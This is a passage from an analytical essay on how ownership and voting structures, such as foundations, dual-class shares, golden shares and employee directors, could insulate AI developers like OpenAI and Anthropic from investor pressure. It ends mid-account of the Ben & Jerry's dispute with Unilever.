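Opinions differ on whether the absence of the word "safety" from the mission weakens this arrangement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, told Fortune that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for something the mission doesn't mention. Fried thinks the change matters little because the agreements with the states deal with safety directly. That seems right for as long as the agreements last. If a future attorney general agreed to loosen them, the directors would be left with a mission broad enough to justify almost any release.

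### What foundation-owned companies show

OpenAI's arrangement is new, but foundations have owned large businesses in northern Europe for more than a century. The Carlsberg Foundation, which supports science, has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but holds about 77% of the votes. In Germany, a charity owns about 94% of Bosch, the engineering group.

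Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than others. Economists might expect such companies to do badly, because nobody at the top owns the profits and no outsider can buy the company and improve it.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues used Danish data and found that foundation-owned companies had less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. The foundation-owned companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour that combined finance, investment and employment. Advocates of the form often cite forty-year survival rates of about 60% for foundation-owned companies and 10% for others.

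These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the difference the foundation caused. Most founders wait until a business is established and profitable before giving it to a foundation, so a foundation-owned company has usually survived its most dangerous years before researchers start tracking it. The founders who choose this form are probably also more patient than most. And a foundation that refuses to sell makes a takeover impossible. Takeovers are a common way for successful companies to disappear, so part of the survival advantage is simply the absence of takeovers. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need similar companies that became foundation-owned by chance, but founders choose this form deliberately.

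The low debt is a particular problem for anyone copying the model in AI. Foundation-owned companies tend to pay for growth out of their own profits, since selling shares dilutes the foundation's stake and borrowing puts it at risk. Carlsberg's foundation had to own more than half of the brewer's capital until 2007, when it relaxed the rule so that Carlsberg could raise money for a large acquisition. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, and having a patient owner doesn't remove a company's need for that much outside capital.

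*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) studied more than a hundred Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. The more separate the foundation's board was from the company's management, the more profitable the company was. This finding is directly relevant to OpenAI's shared directors. The study didn't measure safety, but the likely reason for the result is that people judge a business more clearly when they don't also run it, and that probably applies to risks as well as profits.

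### Selling insulin is part of the mission

Fried and Reiter argue that the European companies are a poor guide to OpenAI because their foundations rarely have to choose between mission and money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds grants for science and medicine from the company's earnings. If Novo Nordisk sells more insulin, patients and shareholders benefit, and the foundation has more to give away. Bosch avoids the conflict for a different reason, which is that it has almost no outside investors.

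Such a foundation can be a demanding owner, using its votes for the sort of purpose an impatient investor might have. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost more than half its market value, its foundation wanted to replace the board faster than the board would accept. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as the company's chair.

OpenAI's mission may require the company to hold back its best product while a rival sells something similar. Novo Nordisk sometimes has to hold back a drug too, but medicines regulators mostly make that decision, rather than its foundation. They judge whether the drug is safe enough and apply the same tests to its competitors. No American regulator has to approve a new AI model before release, so the few part-time directors on OpenAI's committee are trying to do a regulator's job, and their decisions bind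 only OpenAI.

The OpenAI Foundation is a grantmaker that, like the Danish foundations, benefits from a higher share price, but its role in overseeing safety may require it to push the price down. Bosch's ownership structure suggests a way to separate the two roles. The charity that owns most of Bosch receives dividends but has no votes, while a separate body holds about 93% of the votes and almost none of the shares. That body includes people from Bosch's management, so OpenAI would have to choose the members differently. But it could leave the $200 billion and the grants with the present foundation, and give the Class N stock and the safety committee to a second nonprofit with no financial stake in the company.

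## Keeping the votes with founders or long-term holders

Before selling stock to the public, founders of American technology companies often separate votes from ownership, as Bosch does, and keep most of the votes. These extra votes keep the founders in charge, whereas a trust or foundation protects a company by placing outsiders above its investors. Extra votes are easier to set up, but the result depends heavily on who the founders are and how long they stay.

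### How ten votes a share turn a small stake into control

In the most common arrangement, the public buys shares with one vote each and the founders keep supervoting shares with ten. If the founders own a fraction e of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, their part of the vote is

10e / (1 + 9e)

If founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own 20% of the company have 71% of the votes. They have half the votes if they own about 9.1%, and below that the other shareholders can outvote them. Ten-vote shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a founder sells them or gives them away, so founders who want to keep control have to keep much of their wealth in the company. A company can reduce the stake founders need by issuing shares with no votes, as Google did in 2014. If half of a company's stock has no votes, founders need only about 4.5% of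 the company to hold half the votes.

Economists call the gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the equity a wedge. The wider the wedge, the less a controlling holder loses from a bad decision. If a company loses $1 billion in value, a founder who owns 9.1% of it loses $91 million, while one who owns 4.5% loses $45 million.

| Who | Part of the company | Part of the general vote |
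|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% | About 60% |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet | About 12% | Roughly half |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX, before its listing | About 42% | About 79% |
| Seven co-founders, Anthropic | About 9% | About 57%, of which 50.1% comes from one share |

The figure for Zuckerberg's votes comes from Webull, a trading platform. SpaceX has since merged with xAI and sold stock to the public, so Musk's percentages will have changed. Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes may change too. According to a headline in Fortune (2026), Meta created a new class of stock after Zuckerberg told its directors about a possible move out of California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions.

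The four companies also differ in how much of the board these votes can elect. Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect Meta's whole board, but Anthropic's founders can fill only three of seven seats, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the rest.

### One share with 50.1% of the vote

Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares and have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, Lichtenberg reports. If their shares carried ten votes each, keeping that pledge would have left them with less than a quarter of the vote. Anthropic instead asked its shareholders to approve a structure that The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared to that of Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir's three founders hold stock whose votes adjust automatically to keep them just under half of the vote. Anthropic's version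 gives its founders just over half, so they can win a general vote on their own.

They do this through a single Class F share, which belongs to a company called the Founder LLC. Suppose the Class A shares, the kind the public buys, have N votes between them. The Class F share must have 50.1% of the total, so its number of votes F satisfies F / (F + N) = 0.501. This gives

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × N ≈ 1.004N

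If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic sells another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 12.05 billion, so new stock cannot dilute its voting power.

The share also has no claim on profits, so the founders' money is in their ordinary stock, and they can part with nearly all of that. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, cites a press estimate that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. On that basis, the founders' position could change like this:

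| The seven founders together | Ordinary shares | Part of the company | Value at $83 | Class F's part of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 1.68 billion | 9.3% | $139 billion | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | 336 million | 1.9% | $28 billion | 50.1% |
| After giving away 98% | 34 million | 0.19% | $2.8 billion | 50.1% |

In the last row, the founders own about one share in 540 and still control every general vote. Zuckerberg would lose control of Meta long before his stake fell that low.

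The founders' ordinary shares also have votes, and they carry more weight than their percentage of the company suggests because so many other shares have none. Zinner gives Amazon's stake as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%, all of it non-voting, and Vonk puts the stake of Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund at 6.5%. With roughly a third of the company's shares not voting, the founders' 9.3% stake gives them about 14% of the Class A votes, which adds another seven percentage points to their share of the total vote.

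### When the founders disagree or leave

The Founder LLC decides its vote by a majority of its members, who are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are divided three against three over a merger. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the merger, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and the merger passes, as it would have without the special share. This gives public shareholders influence over the outcome when the founders are deadlocked, but it also means that three founders who know the public agrees with them have little reason to compromise.

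The Class F share expires once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days, so its sunset clause has no fixed date. Vonk notes that this could happen in five years or thirty. If only three founders remained and a majority of them still decided how to vote, two people could control the general vote while together owning as little as 0.05% of the company.

Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and the board moves to staggered three-year terms. A bidder could not win a majority while the trust fills the other four seats. If the trust had lost that power and shareholders elected all seven directors, a bidder could win two or three seats at the first annual meeting but could not get a fourth until the second. Until then, the sitting directors could block the purchase with a poison pill, which lets every other shareholder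 buy discounted new stock if the bidder's holding passes a set limit.

A staggered board is a strong defence against hostile takeovers. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, found that no hostile bidder between 1996 and 2000 won control through elections at a company with an effective staggered board. Researchers disagree about whether staggered boards are good for shareholders. Bebchuk and Cohen (2005), in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, found that companies with staggered boards were worth less. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards, and found that value tended to rise after adoption, especially at companies that did a lot of research. As KSL notes, most large American companies have gone back to electing every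 director each year.

As a "controlled company", Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's rule on nominating committees, and it also doesn't need a majority of independent directors or an independent pay committee. It still needs an independent audit committee, so managers cannot sit on the committee that checks the accounts. Anthropic's controlled status depends on the trust's majority, so it would presumably survive the end of the Class F share.

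### How these companies perform

Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

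These returns are weaker evidence for founder control than they look. Buyers knew about the votes and factored them into the price they paid, so a high return only means that the company did better than they expected. The founders of the most promising companies are also in the best position to insist on extra votes. Finally, the returns cover only three years, and the structure may last for decades.

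The advantage seems to disappear over longer periods. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, matched companies that had several classes of shares with similar companies that had one. Those with several classes were worth more relative to their assets when they listed, but the difference was gone after six to nine years. Over the same period, the gap between founders' share of the votes and their share of the equity tended to widen as they sold stock and kept their votes. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, reached a similar result and also found that, as they aged, companies with several classes fell behind the others in profit margins, productivity and innovation.

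The companies in these studies were not assigned their share structures at random, and a founder who keeps control for twenty years may be a different sort of manager than one who gives it up. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a founder who understood an industry at its beginning has an advantage over outsiders that is unlikely to last forever.

### The case against permanent control

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by the corporate law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, argues against supervoting shares without an end date. One of its examples is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom with about 80% of the votes and a tenth of the equity. In 2016 Redstone was over 90 and in court over whether he was still mentally competent, but Viacom's other shareholders could not remove him.

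Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why a controlling founder will rarely give up power voluntarily, even when everyone would gain. Suppose ending Anthropic's Class F share would one day raise the company's value by $50 billion, and the founders had by then given away 98% of their stock. Their part of the gain would be about $93 million. Few people would give up control of one of the most important companies in the world for that amount.

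Their remedy is a sunset after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders independent of the founder vote for an extension. Some evidence suggests that investors value such a limit. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the SEC, compared American companies that had listed with several classes of shares over a 15-year period, close to half of which had a sunset. Seven years or more after listing, companies with permanent control traded at a substantial discount to those with a sunset. Few companies had been listed that long, so the size of the discount is uncertain.

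For an AI developer, the drawback of this remedy is that a vote of outside shareholders in year ten would give the decision to the investors the structure is supposed to resist, perhaps when the company's models are most dangerous. The charter could give that vote to a mission guardian instead. Anthropic's trust, for example, could decide every ten years whether the founders had earned another ten years of control. This would make the founders accountable without making the company easier to buy. The clause would need its own protection, because the founders might try to remove the trust before the vote.

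### Founders who can afford to lose money

The best argument for founder control at an AI company is that founders can sacrifice profit and outside shareholders cannot stop them. Anthropic's founders claim this freedom in the letter that accompanies the prospectus. According to Vonk's summary, they promise to keep advertising out of Claude and to keep the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if competitors gain from it.

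The gap between founders' voting power and their financial stake, which worries Bebchuk and Kastiel, makes such a sacrifice easier. If a safety delay cost Anthropic $2 billion in value, the founders would together lose about $186 million at today's holdings, and about $37 million after giving away 80% of their stock. But they would lose the same amount if a reckless release cost the company $2 billion. Having less money at stake makes founders freer to choose either course, and nothing in the share structure encourages them to choose the safer one.

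The valuation studies can't settle whether this freedom is worth having, because they measure a company's value to its shareholders but not its effect on the public. A company that held back a profitable model to protect the public would be worth less to its shareholders, so it would look badly run in the data.

The founders' stated intentions are therefore better evidence, though not very strong. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic would slow the development of more powerful models only as part of an industry-wide effort, and its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI before its rivals do. Founders with these beliefs may use their votes to keep the company racing to build more powerful models.

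Majority control also doesn't free a founder from pressure over the share price. Meta's stock lost about 64% of its value in 2022, partly because investors disliked Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. That October the investor Brad Gerstner asked Meta in an open letter to cut staff costs by 20% and limit spending on the virtual-reality project to $5 billion a year. Shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg, and the project lost more in 2023 than the $13.7 billion it had lost in 2022. But within weeks of the letter Meta laid off 11,000 people. Zuckerberg's votes protected the project he cared about most but left much of the staff unprotected. Safety research at a founder-controlled company is likewise secure for as long as the founders value it.

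Shareholders can still sue a controlling founder, but mainly over self-dealing. If a founder's other business sold computing power to the company at an inflated price, a Delaware court could order the founder to repay the difference. Since 2025, though, Delaware has protected most such deals from challenge if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the unaffiliated votes approved them in good faith. An honest decision about safety generally doesn't breach a founder's duty to shareholders, even if the result is disastrous.

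### More votes for anyone who waits

Supervoting shares give founders extra votes because they are founders. Some countries and companies have instead tried to reward patience in any shareholder, by adding votes to shares that the same person has held for some time.

Under the Florange law of 2014, a share in a French listed company gets a second vote once its holder has kept it registered in their own name for two years. A company can opt out if two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting favour doing so.

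In practice, the law favours holders who never trade, although the double votes would cancel out if every shareholder waited two years. If nobody else qualifies, a shareholder with 15% of a company has 26% of the votes, and one with just over a third has a majority. Large foreign funds may also hold for years, but they seldom qualify because they usually keep their shares in a bank's name.

The first big beneficiary was the French state. In April 2015 it owned 15% of the carmaker Renault, whose board had proposed opting out. The government spent about €1.2 billion to raise its stake to nearly 20% just before the meeting. About 60% of the votes were for opting out, short of the two-thirds needed, so the state got its double votes. Nissan, Renault's Japanese partner, owned 15% of Renault without any votes and saw this as a threat to its independence. After months of argument, the state agreed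 to limit its votes on most matters to 17.9%. In 2017 it sold the extra shares, which it had bought to win one vote, even though the law was meant to encourage long-term ownership.

Several large companies did opt out, including the bank BNP Paribas and the industrial gas producer Air Liquide. Air Liquide rewards long-term holders with money instead, paying 10% higher dividends on shares that a holder has kept registered for more than two years, and it caps the bonus so that no large holder benefits much. This gives small investors a reason to stay without changing who controls the company. A developer that pays no dividends can't copy it, and Anthropic expects to pay none for now.

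If Anthropic had given shares more votes the longer they were held, Amazon and Google would have benefited. They have been investors for years and together own 28% of the company. If all shares had votes and only theirs counted double, they would cast about 44% of the total. Both sell Anthropic computing power, and Google builds competing models. They are patient investors, but their interests differ from Anthropic's mission, so Anthropic was wise to give them shares without votes.

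An American company that wants such a system also has to adopt it before it lists. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange forbid listed companies to reduce the votes of existing shareholders, and both give time-based voting as an example of a forbidden change. The same rule stops a listed company from issuing new supervoting stock to its founders. Anthropic issued its Class F share immediately before its offering closed, and OpenAI would have to make the same choice before its own offering.

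### An exchange for patient companies

Eric Ries, the entrepreneur who wrote *The Lean Startup*, tried to encourage long-term thinking through the rules of a stock exchange. An early plan for the Long-Term Stock Exchange would have increased shareholders' votes as they held their shares, up to ten times the original number after ten years. After the SEC approved the exchange in 2019, it adopted rules that left out the extra votes. These rules require listed companies to publish policies on five subjects, including how they measure success over years and decades, how executive pay reflects long-term results and how the board oversees long-term strategy.

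The policies are public, which helps outsiders, but the company writes them itself, and the exchange's main penalty for breaking the rules is to remove the listing. Removal would do little harm to the companies now on the exchange, because they are also listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Their shares trade on other markets, so short-term investors can buy them as easily as long-term investors can.

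Twilio, which makes communications software, and Asana, which makes project management software, became the first companies to list there in August 2021. Only a handful of companies have ever joined. Twilio's founder, Jeff Lawson, also held supervoting shares, but their extra votes expired in June 2023 under a seven-year sunset. Activist investors were already pressing for changes, and by the end of the year one of them wanted Twilio to sell itself or part of its business. Lawson stepped down as chief executive in January 2024. The investors had a reasonable complaint, since Twilio's shares had fallen more than 80% from their 2021 peak. But Twilio's published commitment to the long term did not replace the votes Lawson had lost.

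## Directors and veto rights held by government or employees

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and nobody outside the company chose its founders. The public could have a say in a company through government or through the company's employees. Governments have appointed directors to private companies and have held "golden shares", single shares that let the holder veto specified decisions. German law lets employees elect directors. All three arrangements have been used in other industries. In 2026, politicians and AI developers also proposed giving the public a stake in AI companies.

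### Three presidential seats at Comsat

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that would run satellite links for profit. It was a compromise between senators who wanted the government to own the satellites and telephone companies that wanted to own them. The Communications Satellite Act gave Comsat fifteen directors. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three for three-year terms with the Senate's consent.

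If the two groups of shareholders disagreed, the president's directors could decide the matter. That influence shrank as the telephone companies sold their stock, because ordinary shareholders came to elect all twelve other directors.

The first directors the president appointed to Comsat's board were the union leader George Meany, the chairman of General Motors and the president of the University of California. The act that set up the company didn't say how their job differed from that of the other twelve directors. Herman Schwartz, a law professor, doubted in the Harvard Law Review in 1965 that such directors could do much for the public. Comsat succeeded as a business, but no well-known decision of its board seems to have depended on the president's appointees. The public's main protection was the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated Comsat's prices. The seats lasted until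 2000, when Congress repealed the special rules for Comsat and Lockheed Martin bought the company.

Under an 1864 law, the U.S. government appointed five directors of the Union Pacific Railroad, who could not own its stock and had to answer the Secretary of the Interior's questions about the railroad. These directors did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal, in which the railroad's insiders overpaid a construction company they owned and sold shares in that company cheaply to congressmen. One of those congressmen, James Brooks, was also a government director.

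### One share in U.S. Steel

In June 2025 President Trump approved the sale of U.S. Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel on condition that the government receive a golden share. S&P Global reports that experts considered this unprecedented. The single Class G share carries these vetoes, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025):

| Decision the holder can block | Until |
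|---|---|
| Changing the company's name, or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or the company abroad | No date listed |
| Closing, idling or selling plants | End of 2035, but end of 2027 for Granite City Works in Illinois |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | End of 2030 |
| Cutting or delaying $10.8 billion of planned investment | No date listed |
| Buying an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | No date listed |

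Trump holds the vetoes personally while in office. After he leaves, they pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, which report to the sitting president. Trump admitted he was "a little concerned" about what a future president might do with so much control.

Within three months, the government had threatened to use the share. U.S. Steel had told 800 workers at Granite City that production would stop in November, though they would still be paid. Paoli (2025) reports in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and said Trump would use the share to stop this. The company dropped the plan within days. Anthropic's trustees, by comparison, would have to persuade or replace directors to block a decision.

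The share also affected the company's talks with its union in 2026. The union had opposed both the sale and the share, but it entered the talks with some job protections that it would normally have had to bargain for, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). The share does not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants, one of the union's main fears. In November the two sides reached a tentative contract that included $4.5 billion of investment at union sites, as WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reports. It is unclear how much the golden share contributed to this outcome.

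A golden share in an AI developer could let a government veto the release of a model that has not passed an outside test, or the sale of a model to a foreign buyer. Two European Court of Justice rulings, issued on the same day in 2002, offer some guidance on how to write one. The court struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because investors could not tell when the government would use it. It upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies because the government could oppose only specified decisions about strategic assets, had to act within a deadline and give reasons, and could be overruled by a court.

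### Half the seats for German employees

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. Under a 1976 law, employees elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 workers in Germany. Shareholders can still outvote them, because the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. In most companies with 500 to 2,000 workers, employees elect a third of the supervisory board.

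Economists have long worried that giving employees board seats discourages investment. Once the owners have paid for a factory, powerful workers could demand higher wages from its profits, so the owners might not build it. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tested this using a change in the law. Stock corporations with fewer than 500 workers had to keep giving employees a third of board seats if they had incorporated before 10 August 1994, but not if they incorporated later. The study compared companies formed shortly before and after that date, and checked the difference against another type of company that the change did not affect.

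Companies with employee directors had more buildings and machinery than companies without them, both in total and per worker. They did not pay similar workers noticeably higher wages, they outsourced less, and their profits were not clearly different. The economists suggest that a board seat lets workers bargain over investment or helps the two sides talk regularly. Employees who hope to stay for twenty years also have reason to care whether the company replaces its machines.

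The study covers smaller companies where employees had a third of the board seats. For larger ones, *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2004) found that the stock market valued companies with equal employee representation 31% lower than those with one-third. But equal representation applies only to the largest companies, which differ from the others in many ways.

The German result may not carry over to AI developers, whose researchers receive much of their pay in shares and can easily find another job, so they have less reason than a steelworker to worry about the company's next twenty years and more reason to worry about its share price. But they know what the models can do, and a director they elected could raise a concern about a rushed test that managers had kept from the board.

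### Proposals for AI companies

The most ambitious proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would transfer half the ownership of the largest AI companies to a public fund. It would apply to any company whose AI business takes in at least $200 million a year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, press release, 18 June 2026) bases its $7 trillion figure on the companies' valuations at the time.

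Companies would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, so someone who had owned 10% would own 5%. The rule applies to every class of share. If that includes shares with no claim on profits, Anthropic would have to issue a second Class T share. The trust and the government would then each hold half of the votes for the trust's four board seats, so neither could fill a seat alone.

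A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on each company's board. The president would nominate the commissioners from names Congress supplies, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one seat would go to an AI safety expert, and no more than four members could belong to the same party.

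Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted that the bill was unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. But the idea of a public stake also appealed to Trump, who spoke that month of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund, and Anthropic had listed national funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas.

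In July Sam Altman reportedly suggested a smaller version, in which each leading AI company would give the government 5% of its equity (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang 2026) describes OpenAI as trying to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and the division of its profits. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). No developer appears to have given the government any shares since.

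A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $43 billion at the company's March valuation. But ordinary shares would give the government no say over OpenAI's directors, because the foundation's special stock elects them all. The government accepted a similarly passive role at the chipmaker Intel when it took a stake of about 10% in August 2025. It has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake like that gives taxpayers a share of the profits but does nothing to make a company more careful.

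Board seats for employees have attracted less attention. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed that employees elect at least 40% of the directors at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, a group that would now include the largest AI developers. The bill never reached a vote. Anthropic's employees can vote on a few matters through their Class E stock, but not for directors.

### Whose instructions the director follows

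Directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whoever appointed them. The directors the president appointed to Comsat's board had fixed terms and no instructions, so they could act like the other directors, and apparently did. German law likewise requires employee directors to serve the company's interests, and nobody may give them binding orders, but they need their colleagues' votes to be re-elected.

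The U.S. Steel share comes with a board seat whose holder has much less independence. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President* (Trump, 2025) gave the seat to David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and the power to use the vetoes to William Kimmitt, another Commerce official. Each appointment ends when the official leaves the government, unless Trump directs otherwise. A director in that position can hardly ignore the president's wishes, even where the law requires him to put the company first.

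Sanders's bill addresses this conflict explicitly by requiring the fund's directors to pursue the commission's goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company" and barring shareholders from suing them for it. However, the five goals of worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency can conflict with each other. Delaying a risky model might serve public safety while threatening solvency and jobs, so these directors would have nearly as much freedom as those of a Delaware public benefit corporation.

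### What happens to secrets learned on the board

A director who learns that a model failed a safety test usually cannot tell the public. In Germany, supervisory board members, including employee representatives, can go to prison for revealing company secrets. Members put on the board by a public authority may report to that authority, but the officials who receive the report must also keep it confidential.

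In the United States, Delaware judges have allowed directors to share information with the investor who appointed them if everyone understood that they represented that investor. A government could perhaps rely on the same principle. But the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, so much of what a government-appointed director passed on would stay in government files, like the briefings that California's attorney general receives from OpenAI.

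These devices therefore do little for disclosure on their own. Outsiders know who holds the government's seat at U.S. Steel because Trump's letter appeared in the Federal Register, but they learned about Lutnick's phone call from anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal. A law that created public directors for AI companies would also have to specify which safety findings those directors could publish, and when.

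### Political pressure can be just as short-sighted

At Granite City, the government overrode U.S. Steel's business decision, which is what insulation from investors is supposed to allow, but it did so to keep a plant running in a politically important industry. Noah (2026) argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the golden share had put Trump "in a bind" as the midterms approached. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Portside that the share is "a wild card" for workers under a president without a firm commitment to unions.

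A president with a golden share in an AI developer might use it to block a dangerous release, or might allow the release and block layoffs before an election. The president could not use the veto to force the company to release anything faster, but could offer to permit a merger in return for a favour.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". The financial dividends, however, are a problem. Sanders's proposed fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion, which is roughly $1,000 per person. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, and that Sanders expected the money to come from the companies' dividends. Because private investors would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share, the companies would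 have to pay out $700 billion a year, though many of them make no profit. Once voters expected the money, they could put more short-term pressure on the companies than any hedge fund would.

Volkswagen shows that even a board with many public representatives can fail the public. Employees elect ten of its twenty supervisory directors, and the state of Lower Saxony, which holds a fifth of the votes and can block major decisions, appoints two more. Volkswagen nevertheless sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. American researchers and regulators uncovered the fraud in 2015. Most of the board may not have known about it, but employees and the state both depended on the jobs those cars supported, and neither group's directors were chosen to protect the people who breathed the exhaust.

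R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that calls for political control accompany every major technological revolution. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether control would help with the race between developers, which insulating one company from market pressure cannot stop. American Action Forum objects that directors with the same agenda on every board could lead rivals to coordinate. That would be a serious fault for ordinary products, but it might be the best argument for the bill when it comes to AI safety, since a commission represented at every large American developer could arrange for them all to delay a dangerous type of model. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, and a joint delay might well break that rule.

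## When mission guardians and investors have clashed

Government directors usually answer to whoever appointed them. Mission guardians, such as Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors, can override investors who did not appoint them and often answer only to one another.

Critics more often predict that mission guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money, partners' computing power and the goodwill of staff who own shares. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter instead expect that guardians may do too much, because nobody can remove them. Guardians and investors have fought openly at two companies, an ice cream maker and OpenAI, and both cases give some support to each prediction.

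### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the business to support progressive causes. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to win the deal.

According to Fried and Reiter, the board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. They had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They also directed the company's charitable giving and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

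Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not mention. It also appointed the chief executive, who directed all the staff. The independent directors could forbid certain things, but they had no employees of their own to carry out what they wanted.

For two decades the two sides kept their quarrels private. The directors approved ice cream flavours that supported Barack Obama and action on climate change. By their own account, they also talked Unilever out of closing a Vermont factory in 2008. They considered suing more than once.

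### The Israeli licence

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream since the late 1980s, and sold it both in Israel and in the territories Israel captured in 1967. Under Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, the company's independent directors decided that sales in those territories were inconsistent with its values. Israeli law bars companies from discriminating between customers by location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the territories while continuing to sell in Israel. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired in December 2022.

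The chief executive had a sentence added to the announcement saying that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors had not agreed to it and could only complain to NBC News that the statement did not reflect their position.

The 2000 agreement gave both sides some support. It put the directors in charge of brand integrity, which included licensing the trademark, and Unilever in charge of operations, which included running a foreign business. Fried and Reiter take the company's historical mission to cover matters such as sustainability and ingredients, and argue that the directors had strayed from it. But the mission statement they quote also commits the company to eliminating injustices in "international communities" and describes the mission as "nonpartisan", so reasonable directors could have read it either way.

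At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined the company's board in July 2022.

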